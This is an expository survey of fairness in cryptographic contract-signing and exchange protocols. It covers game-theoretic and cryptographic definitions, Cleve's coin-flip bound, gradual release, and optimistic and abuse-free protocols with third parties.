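# Fairness in contract-signing and exchange protocols: cryptographic and game-theoretic notions and what each guarantees

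## Exchange protocols and two meanings of fairness

An exchange protocol is a fixed sequence of messages by which parties who do not trust each other swap items, such as digital signatures, secrets or money. In contract signing, the items are signatures on the same text. The difficulty is that whoever sends first cannot take the item back. The parties also cannot send at the same instant. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that an item consists of many bits and either side can break off the transmission partway, so at some moment one party has an advantage.

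Researchers use the word "fair" for two different guarantees in exchange protocols. In cryptography, a protocol is fair if no adversary, whatever its aims, can get an honest party's item and leave that party with nothing. In game theory, a protocol is fair if no party gains by deviating from it, given how much each party values each outcome.

### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob have agreed on the text of a contract, and each wants the other's digital signature on it. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The table gives their payoffs, which are numbers for how much each of them values each possible outcome of the exchange.

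| Outcome | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold the other's signature | 3 | 3 |
| Neither holds the other's signature | 0 | 0 |
| Only Alice holds the other's signature | 5 | −2 |
| Only Bob holds the other's signature | −2 | 5 |

If Bob has Alice's signature but she does not have his, that signature is worth more to him than a finished contract, because he can enforce the deal if it turns out well for him and ignore it if it does not.

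Suppose they use a plain swap, in which Alice sends her signature and then Bob sends his. Once he has hers, Bob gets 3 by replying and 5 by staying silent, so he stays silent. Alice can foresee this. Sending would leave her with −2 and not sending would leave her with 0, so she doesn't send. Both end with 0, although both would have preferred 3. If Bob went first, he would face the same problem. Buttyán and Hubaux (2000), in *Toward a Formal Model of Fair Exchange*, note that this problem of the first signer can discourage transactions that both sides want.

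The order of the four numbers matters more here than their size. Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, use the same ordering for any joint computation: each party most prefers to be the only one with the correct result, then for both to have it, then for neither to have it, and least prefers to be the only one without it, with ties allowed among the last three. Buttyán and Hubaux use a simpler convention, in which a party gets 1 for receiving the other's item for free, −1 for giving its own away for nothing, and 0 for either a completed exchange or no exchange. This convention records who cheated whom but leaves out any reason to trade, so the table above gives a finished contract its own value.

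### What the parties can do, and what counts as a gain

A party aborts when it stops sending messages before the protocol ends, as Bob does in the plain swap. A fail-stop party follows the protocol except that it may abort at any point. A malicious party may do anything its computing power allows, such as garbling messages or inventing new ones, even if it gains nothing or harms itself.

In *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, Asharov, Canetti and Hazay separate what a party can do from why it does it. They study a game in which each party chooses, before every message, only whether to continue or abort. They consider both a player who makes that choice to raise a payoff and an adversary who makes it arbitrarily.

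A trusted third party is an outsider that everyone assumes will follow its instructions. It makes the exchange easy, because Alice and Bob can both send it their signatures, and it checks them and forwards both or neither. Buttyán and Hubaux do not count it as a player, since it has no choices to make.

Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with an ideal world, an imagined setting in which a trusted third party does the whole job. In the version that Groce and Katz use, each party sends the third party either its input or an abort symbol. If anyone sends the symbol, both parties get it back; otherwise both get their results. Under the definition in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008), a protocol is secure if, for every adversary attacking it, some adversary in the ideal world could have brought about a result that no efficient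 test can distinguish from the real one. Bob cannot obtain Alice's signature in the ideal world unless Alice obtains his, so he cannot do it in the real protocol either. A weaker standard, security with abort, uses an ideal world in which the adversary may take its own result and then stop the third party from serving anyone else. A protocol that meets only this standard can protect secrets and compute correctly and still let Bob obtain Alice's signature without Alice obtaining his.

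All such statements allow an exception for events of negligible probability, such as Bob correctly guessing Alice's secret key. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the keys). For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

The central game-theoretic notion here is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. In the plain swap, "Nobody sends anything" is an equilibrium, but "Alice sends, Bob replies" is not, because Bob raises his payoff from 3 to 5 by not replying. Katz's *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography* adapts this notion to cryptography as the computational Nash equilibrium, with two changes. Only strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently count as deviations, and a gain counts only if it is more than negligible.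 Without the second change, Bob's chance of a lucky guess would rule out every equilibrium.

### The two definitions side by side

The definitions appear below for the case where Bob may deviate. Each must also hold with the names exchanged.

| | Complete fairness | Game-theoretic fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Given in advance | The protocol | The protocol and both parties' payoffs |
| Bob may use | Every efficient strategy | Every efficient strategy |
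| Alice | Follows the protocol | Follows the protocol |
| Condition | The probability that Bob ends with Alice's signature while Alice ends without his is negligible | Bob's expected payoff exceeds what he gets by following the protocol (here 3) by at most a negligible amount |

Complete fairness must hold against a wide range of adversary behavior. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, defines it through a contest between an adversary and one honest player, with a trusted third party available. The adversary controls the network, chooses the texts to be signed and picks the public key for the signature that the honest player expects in return. It may delay the honest player's requests to the third party but must eventually let them through. The adversary wins if it obtains a valid signature from the honest player and the honest player does not hold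 the one due in exchange. The protocol is fair if no efficient adversary can win with more than negligible probability, and the definition does not involve payoffs.

As the second row of the table shows, both definitions cover every strategy Bob could feasibly use, not only the selfish ones. They differ in whose payoff they constrain. Buttyán and Hubaux write several kinds of fairness in one notation, in which a completed exchange is worth 0 to each side. Their safe fairness, which is close to complete fairness, requires that Alice, the honest party, get a payoff of at least 0 whatever strategy Bob uses. Their Nash equilibrium fairness instead requires that Bob's own payoff be at most 0 whatever strategy he uses. In the Alice and Bob example, Alice's lower bound is 0 and Bob's upper bound is 3.

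The floor protects Alice regardless of Bob's motives, whereas the ceiling protects her by making cheating unprofitable, which works only if Bob cares about profit and the payoffs in the model are his real ones. Groce and Katz stress that calling a protocol rationally fair "makes no sense" until one has stated the payoffs and the probabilities of the parties' inputs, and that the same protocol can be fair for one set of payoffs and unfair for another.

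Neither definition protects a party from its own carelessness. If Bob hands over his signature and never collects Alice's, she ends with 5 and he with −2, but complete fairness still holds because Alice was the honest one. Buttyán and Hubaux have a stricter notion, which requires that neither party gain or lose anything as long as one of them behaves correctly. In their example, a certified e-mail protocol fails this requirement when the sender neglects to fetch the proof of delivery from a third party, while the recipient collects both the mail and a proof of its origin.

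### What each definition leaves open

Suppose a protocol hides from both parties the round in which the signatures become usable, so that aborting is a gamble. Even if Bob aborts at the best moment, he has a 50 per cent chance of ending up as the only one with a signature, and otherwise neither party gets one. His expected payoff from aborting is ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, while following the protocol gives him 3. If the same holds for Alice, the protocol is game-theoretically fair. It is far from completely fair, because if Bob aborts anyway, he cheats Alice half the time and leaves her with −1 on average. Aborting would give Bob a higher expected payoff than following the protocol only if his chance of successful cheating exceeded 60 per cent, since 5 × 0.6 = 3.

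The calculation changes if Bob wants Alice to lose. Aborting lowers his expected payoff in the table by half a unit but gives him an even chance of seeing her lose, so he prefers to abort if her loss is worth more than 1 to him. At a value of 2, he expects ½ × (5 + 2) = 3.5 from aborting. Buttyán and Hubaux mention this exception in passing when they say that a cheater gains nothing "apart from malicious joy". Bob also expects 3.5 from aborting, and so aborts, if a lone signature is worth 7 to him but the designer assumed 5. He may also abort if he likes to gamble, because the definition uses averages, which, as Katz remarks, describe only players who are indifferent to risk. Some designers deliberately accept these limitations and build what the literature calls rational exchange, in which cheating may hurt the honest party but does not benefit the cheater.

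These changes do not affect complete fairness, but complete fairness does not ensure that both parties want to finish the exchange. Suppose that Bob has had a better offer since the negotiations, so that a contract signed by both is now worth −1 to him. He enters a completely fair protocol, aborts at the first message and ends with 0, as does Alice. Complete fairness holds, but Alice does not get the contract that was worth 3 to her. Following the protocol is not an equilibrium for these payoffs, because Bob does better by leaving. No other protocol could change that, since he would send the abort symbol even to a trusted third party. For this reason, Groce and Katz warn that a completely fair protocol need not be rationally fair.

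Katz had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a completely fair protocol is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. The two conclusions are compatible because they use different baselines. Katz compares the real protocol with whatever the parties would do in the ideal world, including sending the abort symbol. If Bob would have backed out with a trusted third party, then backing out of the real protocol is consistent with that baseline. On this reading, complete fairness resembles game-theoretic fairness required for all payoffs. Katz conjectures that the two coincide, so that any protocol that is an equilibrium for all payoffs would have to be completely fair. This fits a remark in the same survey that treating a player as malicious amounts, to some extent, to treating its payoffs as completely unknown.

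With the payoffs in the first table, complete fairness also gives the equilibrium, because Bob can no longer get 5 and his best remaining payoff is 3. But two parties cannot in general achieve complete fairness without outside help, and the weaker, game-theoretic notion matters most where they cannot.

### Fairness, timeliness and effectiveness

Timeliness, which means that nobody has to wait forever, is easy to confuse with fairness. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, define it separately, as a property of protocols that already satisfy fairness, and cite a protocol by Boyd and Foo that lacks it. In that protocol, the first signer releases information that lets the second obtain the first signer's signature from the third party later. If the second signer then stops responding, the first may wait indefinitely without learning whether the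 exchange has gone through. Alice, in that position, would not know whether she is bound, and the payoff table does not include that outcome.

Pagnia and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, which they call weak termination. Alice treats the exchange as aborted by default and changes her verdict if a message arrives. Her verdict will eventually be right, but she can never be sure that it is final.

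A protocol is effective if both parties get what they came for whenever both follow it. Asokan and colleagues call this property completeness and define it by a separate contest, in which the adversary tries to stop two honest players from finishing. Effectiveness has to be listed separately because a protocol that instructs Alice and Bob to send nothing is timely and passes both fairness tests, even though it exchanges nothing. It passes them because Bob never gets Alice's signature and neither party gains by sending one unasked.

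Even effectiveness is conditional, since Pagnia and colleagues require the exchange to succeed only if neither party wants to abandon it. They assume a network with no upper limit on delays, so Alice cannot tell whether Bob has stopped or his message is just slow. She must be free to give up at some point, and she will sometimes do so even though Bob was following the protocol.

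## 1980–1999: Why two parties alone cannot have full fairness

The plain swap fails because Bob, who sends second, gains nothing by replying. In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued that longer protocols, in which Alice and Bob build up their signatures over many messages, cannot be fair either if the parties make no random choices and no trusted third party takes part.

### The message that completes a signature

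At the start of the protocol, neither party can compute the other's signature on the contract, and at the end both can, so some message must be the first after which one of them can. If Alice sends that message, Bob can now compute her signature and can stop there. Alice still cannot compute his, because she learns nothing by sending a message. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in a survey also titled *Fair Exchange*, quote the original version, in which one party first has enough information after n messages and the other after n′. Each message informs only its receiver, so n and n′ differ, and between them only one party has enough information. Michael Rabin independently made much the same argument in 1981 for the exchange of secrets. Pagnia and colleagues base their version on distrust. Bob will send the message that completes his signature only if he already has what he needs from Alice, and at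 that moment she does not yet have what she needs from him.

Random choices can change which message is decisive, but every completed run still contains one. Anyone can check a signature, so the party who first holds a valid one can recognize it and stop. One of the two parties must be first in at least half of all runs, so that party can cheat with probability at least ½, unless the other can compute the missing signature from what it has already received.

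Even, Goldreich and Lempel point out in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (1985) that the 1980 argument covers protocols in which a single message takes a party from being unable to compute even one bit of the signature to being able to compute all of it. It does not cover protocols in which each message slightly reduces the work needed to find the signature.

### From a fair exchange to a fair coin

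Richard Cleve's 1986 theorem covers protocols in which the parties make random choices, and it concerns a task that looks easier than contract signing. Alice and Bob are far apart and want to agree on a random bit, 0 or 1, that neither can influence. The bias of a bit is the distance between its probability of being 0 and ½.

A completely fair exchange protocol would let two parties flip a fair coin. Alice picks a random bit x and Bob a random bit y. Each sends the other a commitment, which hides the bit and prevents the sender from changing it later. They then use the exchange protocol to swap the openings, which reveal the bits, and both output x ⊕ y, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If the exchange fails, the honest party outputs a fresh random bit. Under the ideal-world definition, Bob learns nothing about x unless Alice also gets y, so he cannot see the result before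 deciding whether to spoil it. The coin is therefore fair up to a negligible bias. Even and colleagues built a similar coin flip from two interleaved exchanges of secret messages, with the parity of the two messages as the outcome. If no two-party protocol can produce a fair coin, none can provide a completely fair exchange.

Manuel Blum's 1982 coin flip illustrates what goes wrong without a fair exchange. In a simple version, Alice sends a commitment to x, Bob replies with y in the open, and Alice opens her commitment. She sees the result before Bob does. If she wants 0 and sees 1, she quits, and Bob has to flip his own coin. He outputs 0 with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, a bias of ¼. Moran, Naor and Segev note in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that Blum's protocol is secure only in a weaker sense, which lets the honest party halt without output once the other has cheated.

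### Cleve's theorem and its proof

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) requires the honest party to output a bit whatever happens. Suppose two honest parties output the same bit with probability ½ + ε after r rounds, where each round is a message from Alice and then one from Bob. Cleve proved that one party can then bias the other's output by at least ε/(4r + 1). If honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the bound is 1/(8r + 2).

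The proof starts from what each party would output if the other quit. Let aᵢ be Alice's output if Bob stops sending from round i on, and let aᵣ₊₁ be her output if he never quits. Let bᵢ be Bob's output if Alice's last message is the one in round i, so b₀ is his output if she never sends anything and bᵣ is his output after a full run. Alice can compute aᵢ before she sends her message in round i, and Bob can compute bᵢ before he sends his.

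The next step is to compare the fallbacks in pairs, changing one member at a time: (a₁, b₀), (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₁), (a₂, b₂), and so on up to (aᵣ₊₁, bᵣ). The parties compute a₁ and b₀ before any message has passed, so these two bits are independent, and if b₀ is a fair coin, they agree with probability ½. The last pair holds the outputs of a full run, which agree with probability ½ + ε. The probability of agreement must therefore rise by a total of ε over the 2r steps from the first pair to the last.

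A cheater can turn any rise into bias. Take the step from (aᵢ, bᵢ₋₁) to (aᵢ, bᵢ), and suppose Alice wants Bob to output 0. She follows the protocol until round i and computes aᵢ. If it is 0, she sends her message for that round and then quits, so Bob outputs bᵢ. If it is 1, she quits without sending it, and he outputs bᵢ₋₁. His output is therefore 0 with probability

Pr[aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = 0] + Pr[aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ₋₁ = 0].

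In a twin strategy, Alice aims for 1 and swaps the roles of 0 and 1. Adding the two probabilities and subtracting ½ for each gives the sum of the two biases:

Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ] + Pr[aᵢ ≠ bᵢ₋₁] − 1 = Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ] − Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁].

This equals the rise in agreement at that step. Bob has a similar pair of strategies for every step in which Alice's fallback changes, and the biases of each pair add up to Pr[aᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ] − Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ]. When the biases of all 4r strategies are added, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the total rise, Pr[aᵣ₊₁ = bᵣ] − Pr[a₁ = b₀].

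One more strategy covers the case in which b₀ is not a fair coin. Let m be the probability of its likelier value. Then a₁ and b₀ may agree with probability as high as m, so the total rise may be as small as ½ + ε − m. But Alice can bias Bob's output by m − ½ by never sending anything. With this strategy included, the biases add up to at least (½ + ε − m) + (m − ½) = ε, so at least one of the 4r + 1 strategies has a bias of at least ε/(4r + 1).

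Blum's coin flip has two rounds, so the proof gives nine strategies. The fallbacks a₁, b₀ and b₁ are fresh random bits, while a₂, b₂ and a₃ all equal x ⊕ y. The two parties' fallbacks agree with probability ½ until Alice opens her commitment, and with probability 1 afterward. Her two strategies at that step split this increase of ½, gaining ¼ each, and the other seven gain nothing. The average gain over all nine is 1/18, which is 1/(8r + 2) for r = 2.

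### What the bound rules out

All of these cheaters are fail-stop parties. They run the honest program, look at their own fallback and decide when to leave, so stronger cryptography does not help. Adding rounds lowers the bound, but slowly. It is 1/802, or about 0.12 per cent, with 100 rounds, and falls below one in a million only at 125,000 rounds. The number of rounds can grow only polynomially with the security parameter, so the bias is never negligible.

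The incentive to cheat depends on the prize. A bias of 1/802 is worth about $1.25 to a player in a coin flip for $1,000, and about $1,250 in one for $1 million. A designer who knows the prize can choose r so that cheating is not worth the trouble, but no fixed r is enough for every prize.

Cleve extended the result to larger groups in which half the members may be faulty. The proof splits the group into two camps, and each of two parties simulates one camp. Niitsoo (2008), in *Fairness in two-party random sampling*, adapted the proof to weighted coins and observed that computing the XOR of two inputs amounts to tossing a fair coin. However, Gordon, Hazay and colleagues found functions to which the theorem does not apply.

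For two decades, the best known protocols had a bias of order 1/√r, and it was unclear how much closer to the bound a protocol could come. In one such protocol, described by Cleve, the parties flip r coins one after another and take the majority. Quitting spoils at most about one coin, which changes the majority with a probability of order 1/√r. At 100 rounds that is on the order of a tenth, far above the bound of 0.12 per cent. Cleve and Impagliazzo proved that no protocol can have a bias of lower order than 1/√r against fail-stop parties with unlimited computing power. According to Moran and colleagues, the same limit applies to any protocol that uses commitments only as a black box.

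In 2009 Moran and colleagues closed the gap with a protocol whose bias is at most 1/(4r − c) for some constant c. They assumed oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one of them without the sender learning which. The protocol relies on a secret round. Neither party has any information about the result before that round, and quitting is essentially useless after it, so a cheater has to guess when to stop. For 100 rounds the bias is about 0.25 per cent, roughly twice the lower bound.

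### Slow networks and crashed machines

In Cleve's model, messages arrive in fixed rounds, so an honest party notices when the other one quits. In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner proved a separate impossibility result for asynchronous networks, which deliver every message eventually but have no upper limit on delays. Nobody cheats in their setting, but a party may crash, meaning it permanently stops sending messages.

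They used a reduction from consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on a value that at least one of them proposed. Such a reduction can work as follows. Suppose Alice and Bob had an exchange protocol that always ends and that succeeds whenever neither of them crashes. Each enters a proposed value, 0 or 1, as the item to exchange. If the exchange succeeds, each knows both values, and both adopt Alice's. If it aborts, one party must have crashed, so the survivor keeps its own value and no other party is left to disagree. The protocol would therefore solve consensus.

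Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved in 1985 that this is impossible on such a network. As the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) states their theorem, any consensus protocol that tolerates even one crash must have an execution that never ends. A shorter argument works for two parties. Alice proposes 1, Bob proposes 0, and the network delays all their messages. Bob may have crashed, so Alice must eventually stop waiting and settle on 1, the only value she knows anyone has proposed. Bob settles on 0 for the same reason. When the messages arrive, Alice and Bob have already settled on different values, although neither crashed.

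Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that malicious withholding and the difficulty of telling a crash from a delay are independent obstacles, and that neither impossibility directly implies the other. If the network had a known limit on delays, Alice could recognise a crash, but Bob could still withhold the last message. If both parties were sure to be honest, nobody would withhold anything, but Alice still could not tell a crash from a delay. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) confirmed the first case, showing that with bounded delays and malicious parties, no solution exists without an identified process that everyone trusts in advance. A network that loses messages is a further obstacle, even for two honest parties who never crash. This is the two generals problem, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may get lost.

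*Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) shows that in asynchronous systems with crashes, some kinds of failure detector make fair exchange solvable but not consensus, and others do the reverse. Failure detectors are components that give hints about who has crashed. A reduction in one model therefore does not make exchange the harder problem in general, although many researchers had assumed it was.

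### Releasing signatures bit by bit

The protocols of the 1980s allow one party to be ahead at times but are designed to keep the lead small. In gradual release, the parties hand over their items in small pieces, so that a party left behind can compute the rest. Even had earlier proposed a different kind of protocol, which Goldreich simplified. In both versions, Bob could in principle compute Alice's signature before she had received anything, but the contract was not valuable enough to justify the computation. Security therefore depended on a payoff, the value of the contract. Even and colleagues designed their 1985 protocol to avoid any reference to this value. Blum independently proposed a similar protocol based on specific number-theoretic assumptions, one of which other researchers soon showed to be false.

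The 1985 protocol has three stages:

1. Alice generates n pairs of random keys. She encrypts a standard message under each key and sends Bob the results, so that he can recognise a correct key when he has one. She also signs a declaration that she is committed to the contract if Bob can present both keys of any one pair. Bob does the same with his own keys.
2. Through oblivious transfer, each party receives one key from each of the other's pairs. The sender does not learn which one.
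3. The parties take turns to send the first bit of every key, then the second bit, and so on to the end.

The second stage makes it hard to send false bits undetected in the third. Alice could falsify one key in a pair to keep Bob from completing it, but he already knows one of the two keys and she does not know which, so he catches her with probability ½ for each pair she falsifies. To keep him from completing any pair, she would have to cheat on all n, and she would escape detection with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, about one in a million for n = 20.

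Bob can still stop after receiving a bit and before sending his own. Suppose the keys are 80 bits long and he stops when he has 40 bits of each key and Alice has 39. To complete a pair, he has to search 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, and she has to search twice as many. If both can test a billion keys per second, a full search takes him 18 minutes and her 37, so neither gains much from stopping.

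If Alice can test only a million keys per second, her search takes 25 days, while his still takes 18 minutes. If the contract gives each side the right to trade shares at a fixed price within a week, in effect only Bob has a usable signature. A thousandfold difference in speed equals a lead of about ten bits. Sending half a bit at a time, as Tom Tedrick proposed, reduces the factor of two but not the factor of a thousand. Bob could offset his advantage by sending his bits ten places ahead, but Alice would have to know how fast his computers are. Even and colleagues explicitly assume that both parties have about the same computing power.

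Even when both parties have equal computing power, the order of the messages favours one side. In *Analysis of Probabilistic Contract Signing*, Norman and Shmatikov used software that calculates the probability of each possible course of a protocol, and found that the 1985 protocol always reaches a state in which the second mover holds a complete pair and the first mover does not. This advantage is brief if the second mover keeps sending messages. Asharov, Canetti and Hazay later linked gradual release to a game-theoretic equilibrium.

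### Promises that bind with rising probability

In a different approach, the parties exchange complete signatures on conditional promises instead of pieces of a signature. In a protocol by Rabin, which Norman and Shmatikov describe, an outsider broadcasts a random whole number between 1 and N every day. Alice signs a promise to be bound if the number on an agreed date is 1, and Bob returns the same promise. They repeat this for each number up to N. If Bob receives Alice's promise for some number and stops without returning his, he has an advantage only if the outsider draws that number, which has probability 1/N. With N = 100, the parties exchange 200 messages to reduce the risk to 1 per cent.

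*A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts*, by Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, applied the same idea but replaced the daily broadcast with a judge who acts only if something goes wrong. Each message is a signed statement that the contract shall be valid with probability p, and p rises with each message. If the exchange breaks off, either party can take its best message to the judge after a cutoff date named in the contract. The judge draws a random number between 0 and 1, keeps it for any later request about the contract, and declares the contract binding on both parties if p is at least that number. The protocol's definition of fairness lets Alice accept a small initial risk v. Whenever Bob's chance of being able to enforce the contract exceeds v, Alice must also be able to enforce it with high probability, given that he can.

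For example, suppose Alice starts at ⅛ and each reply doubles the probability. She sends ⅛, Bob ¼, Alice ½ and Bob 1, and Alice finishes with 1. If Bob stops after receiving her ½, she still holds his ¼. There is then a ¼ chance that both can enforce the contract, a ¼ chance that only Bob can, and a ½ chance that neither can. Using the payoffs from the earlier table, and treating the sole power to enforce the contract as a lone signature, Bob expects ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 2 from stopping, which is less than the 3 he gets by going on.

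Alice has an incentive to withhold the last message. At that point she holds Bob's certain promise and he holds only her promise at probability ½, so she expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 5 = 4 from stopping. Smaller steps reduce this incentive but do not eliminate it. If each reply raises the probability by a tenth instead of doubling it, the exchange takes 24 messages, and the party who receives the first certain promise expects 3.15 from stopping there. The size of the gain also depends on what a lone signature is worth.

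The 1985 version of *A fair protocol for signing contracts* gives as an advantage that the speed of the parties' computers does not matter, since there is nothing to search for. It also states that contract signing cannot be fair without a trusted third party. The protocol's judge is meant to be as weak as possible, keeping no records and never hearing of an exchange between honest parties. The judge can make the random draw using a secret function of the contract, so that the same contract always gets the same number.

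If Bob stops responding, Alice can go to the judge at once, but she must wait until the cutoff date to learn whether she is bound. Norman and Shmatikov studied a variant in which the judge answers immediately. They found that if Bob can delay the judge's messages to Alice while he keeps exchanging promises with her, he can cause an unfair outcome with probability as close to 1 as he likes. The variant is fair only if the judge can reach Alice faster than she and Bob exchange messages.

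## 1997–2006: Contract signing with a third party called only in disputes

Researchers call protocols like that of Ben-Or and colleagues optimistic because the third party acts only when someone cheats, crashes or loses patience. In *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie count that protocol as the first optimistic one. One shortcoming they list is that the judge must be able to tell when the exchange is over, which in practice means a cutoff date.

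Deadlines are hard to choose on a network with no limit on delays. Asokan and colleagues point out that a late deadline leaves one party waiting, while an early one exposes the other to cheating. In 1998 they replaced the deadline with two procedures that let a party ask the third party for a final answer at any time.

They applied this idea in two protocols. One exchanges ordinary signatures of most common kinds, so banks and airlines could keep the formats of their electronic cheques and tickets. Each party first sends its signature encrypted so that only the third party can open it, with a proof that the signature is valid. The other protocol is only for signing contracts, but it is more efficient, and most later analyses concern it.

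### The contract-signing protocol, message by message

Each party draws a secret random number, Nᴬ for Alice and Nᴮ for Bob, and computes its hash, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the number. As Kähler, Küsters and Wilke (2006), in *A Dolev-Yao-based Definition of Abuse-free Protocols*, set it out, the exchange has four messages:

1. Alice sends a promise, which is her signature on both names, the name of the third party, the contract text and the hash of Nᴬ.
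2. Bob sends his promise, which is his signature on Alice's promise and the hash of Nᴮ.
3. Alice sends Nᴬ.
4. Bob sends Nᴮ.

A standard contract consists of the two promises and the two numbers. The parties also agree to accept a replacement contract, in which the third party has signed the two promises, but they do not accept a signature on the text alone.

If Bob's promise does not arrive, Alice can send the third party a signed abort request. Aborting usually means just stopping, but here it means asking for a ruling. If the exchange has not already been resolved, the third party marks it as aborted and returns a signed abort token. Otherwise, it returns the replacement contract. Either party can resolve the exchange by sending the third party both promises. If no abort is on record, the third party signs the promises and returns the replacement contract. Otherwise, it returns the abort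 token. The first request permanently decides the outcome, so the third party has to keep a record of every exchange that reaches it.

| Latest message received | What Alice can do | What Bob can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's promise | Request an abort | Ignore the promise, or add his own and resolve |
| Bob's promise | Request an abort, resolve or continue | Resolve |
| Nᴬ | Resolve if Nᴮ does not come | He already holds a standard contract |
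| Nᴮ | She holds a standard contract | He holds a standard contract |

Suppose Bob is malicious and Alice follows the protocol. Before she releases Nᴬ, he can obtain a contract only by resolving. If he resolves first, the third party answers her abort request with the same replacement contract. If her abort request arrives first, the third party will never issue a replacement, and Bob cannot assemble a standard contract without Nᴬ. After she releases Nᴬ, he may withhold Nᴮ, but she holds both promises and can resolve. The third party cannot answer with an abort token, because only Alice can sign an abort request and she has not done so.

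Now suppose Alice is malicious. Bob releases Nᴮ only after receiving Nᴬ, at which point he has a standard contract. If Nᴬ never comes, he asks the third party to resolve and gets either a replacement contract or an abort token. The token assures him that Alice cannot get a contract either. However, Alice can complete the exchange and then request an abort, which leaves her with both a contract and a token. The token therefore records only the third party's commitment to give no other answer, and does not prove that the deal fell through.

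Neither case depends on what Alice or Bob wants, so the protocol achieves complete fairness with the third party's help. This requires the third party to be honest and messages to and from it to arrive eventually. Neither signer has to wait for the other, so the protocol is also timely.

### Two flaws found by exhaustive search

In *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol* (2000), Shmatikov and Mitchell tested the contract-signing protocol with Murφ, a program that checks whether a stated condition holds in every state a finite system can reach. They added an intruder who controls the network and can store, replay and recombine messages but cannot break the cryptography. To model a dishonest signer, they gave the intruder that signer's secret keys. Murφ found no violation of fairness in a single exchange between honest parties.

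With two exchanges, it found a replay attack. An eavesdropper records Alice's promise and Nᴬ from a completed exchange and later sends the promise to Bob. Bob answers with a fresh promise, the eavesdropper sends the old Nᴬ, and Bob releases his new number. He now believes Alice has signed a second contract with the same text. If Alice is a retailer who regularly places identical orders with Bob, he may ship goods she never ordered. Alice does not know about the exchange, and the third party has no record of it. A date or serial number in the text might alert Bob, but the protocol does not require one.

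The other flaw arises when a dishonest Bob prepares two promises with different random numbers, sends one and keeps the other. Once Alice releases Nᴬ, he combines it with the promise he kept to form a valid standard contract. Alice hears nothing more and resolves, so her replacement contract contains the promise he sent. Both contracts are valid and carry the same text, but they do not match, and the protocol has no rule for this case. Each party holds a valid contract, so the protocol is still fair in the literal sense, but whether the mismatch breaks fairness in a broader sense depends on how a court would read the two documents.

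Both attacks work because nothing ties Nᴬ to a particular promise from Bob. In Shmatikov and Mitchell's repair, Alice signs Nᴬ together with the hash she received from Bob, and Bob signs his last message in the same way. Their search covered only a few exchanges, with at most two requests from the intruder to the third party in each, so it cannot prove that no attack exists.

### Promises that convince only one person

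Between the second and third messages, Alice can choose whether the contract takes effect, and she can prove this to others. Suppose she is selling a painting and holds Bob's signed promise to buy it for $10,000. She shows the promise to Charlie and asks him for $11,000. If Charlie pays, she asks the third party to abort the exchange with Bob. If Charlie refuses, she asks the third party to enforce the contract. Bob gets either a contract or the assurance that there is none, so the exchange is fair, but Alice has used his signature to bargain with someone else.

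To rule this out, Garay and colleagues introduced abuse-freeness, the property that no party can ever prove to an outsider that it has the power both to complete and to cancel the contract. They distinguish off-line attacks, in which the cheater sends the outsider a single message, from on-line attacks, in which the two may converse freely during the exchange.

Their protocol keeps the four-message structure and replaces the promises with private contract signatures. Such a signature convinces the person for whom it was made and nobody else. To make one for Bob on a contract m, Alice encrypts the number 1 under the third party's public key, which gives a ciphertext X. She then attaches a proof of the following statement:

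(X encrypts 1, and the maker can sign m as Alice) or (X encrypts 2, and the maker can sign m as Bob).

The proof does not reveal which half is true. Bob knows that he did not make the proof, so Alice must have. Charlie cannot draw that conclusion, because Bob could have encrypted 2 and proved the other half with his own key. To tell the two cases apart, Charlie would have to distinguish an encryption of 1 from an encryption of 2 without the third party's secret key, which is infeasible under a standard assumption about discrete logarithms.

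A proof that X encrypts 1 turns the private signature into one that anybody can check, because it rules out the half about Bob and so shows that Alice is the signer. Alice can give this proof because she made X, and the third party can give it because it can decrypt X. Bob can see from the start which third party can do this, and he doesn't need to contact it to be sure that the conversion will work.

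In the main protocol, Alice and Bob exchange private signatures and then converted ones. The abort and resolve procedures work much as before, except that a party who resolves must include its own converted signature. The third party converts the other side's private signature and returns the result. After the second message Alice can still decide the outcome, but she can only show Charlie something she could have made herself.

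Asokan and colleagues' protocol for ordinary signatures also resists off-line abuse, but requires more computation. To keep the probability of failure to 2⁻ᵏ, each side performs 2k + 4 exponentiations (84 for k = 40), the slow step in such schemes. The private contract signatures of Garay and colleagues require 32 for any k, but they restrict the parties to one type of signature.

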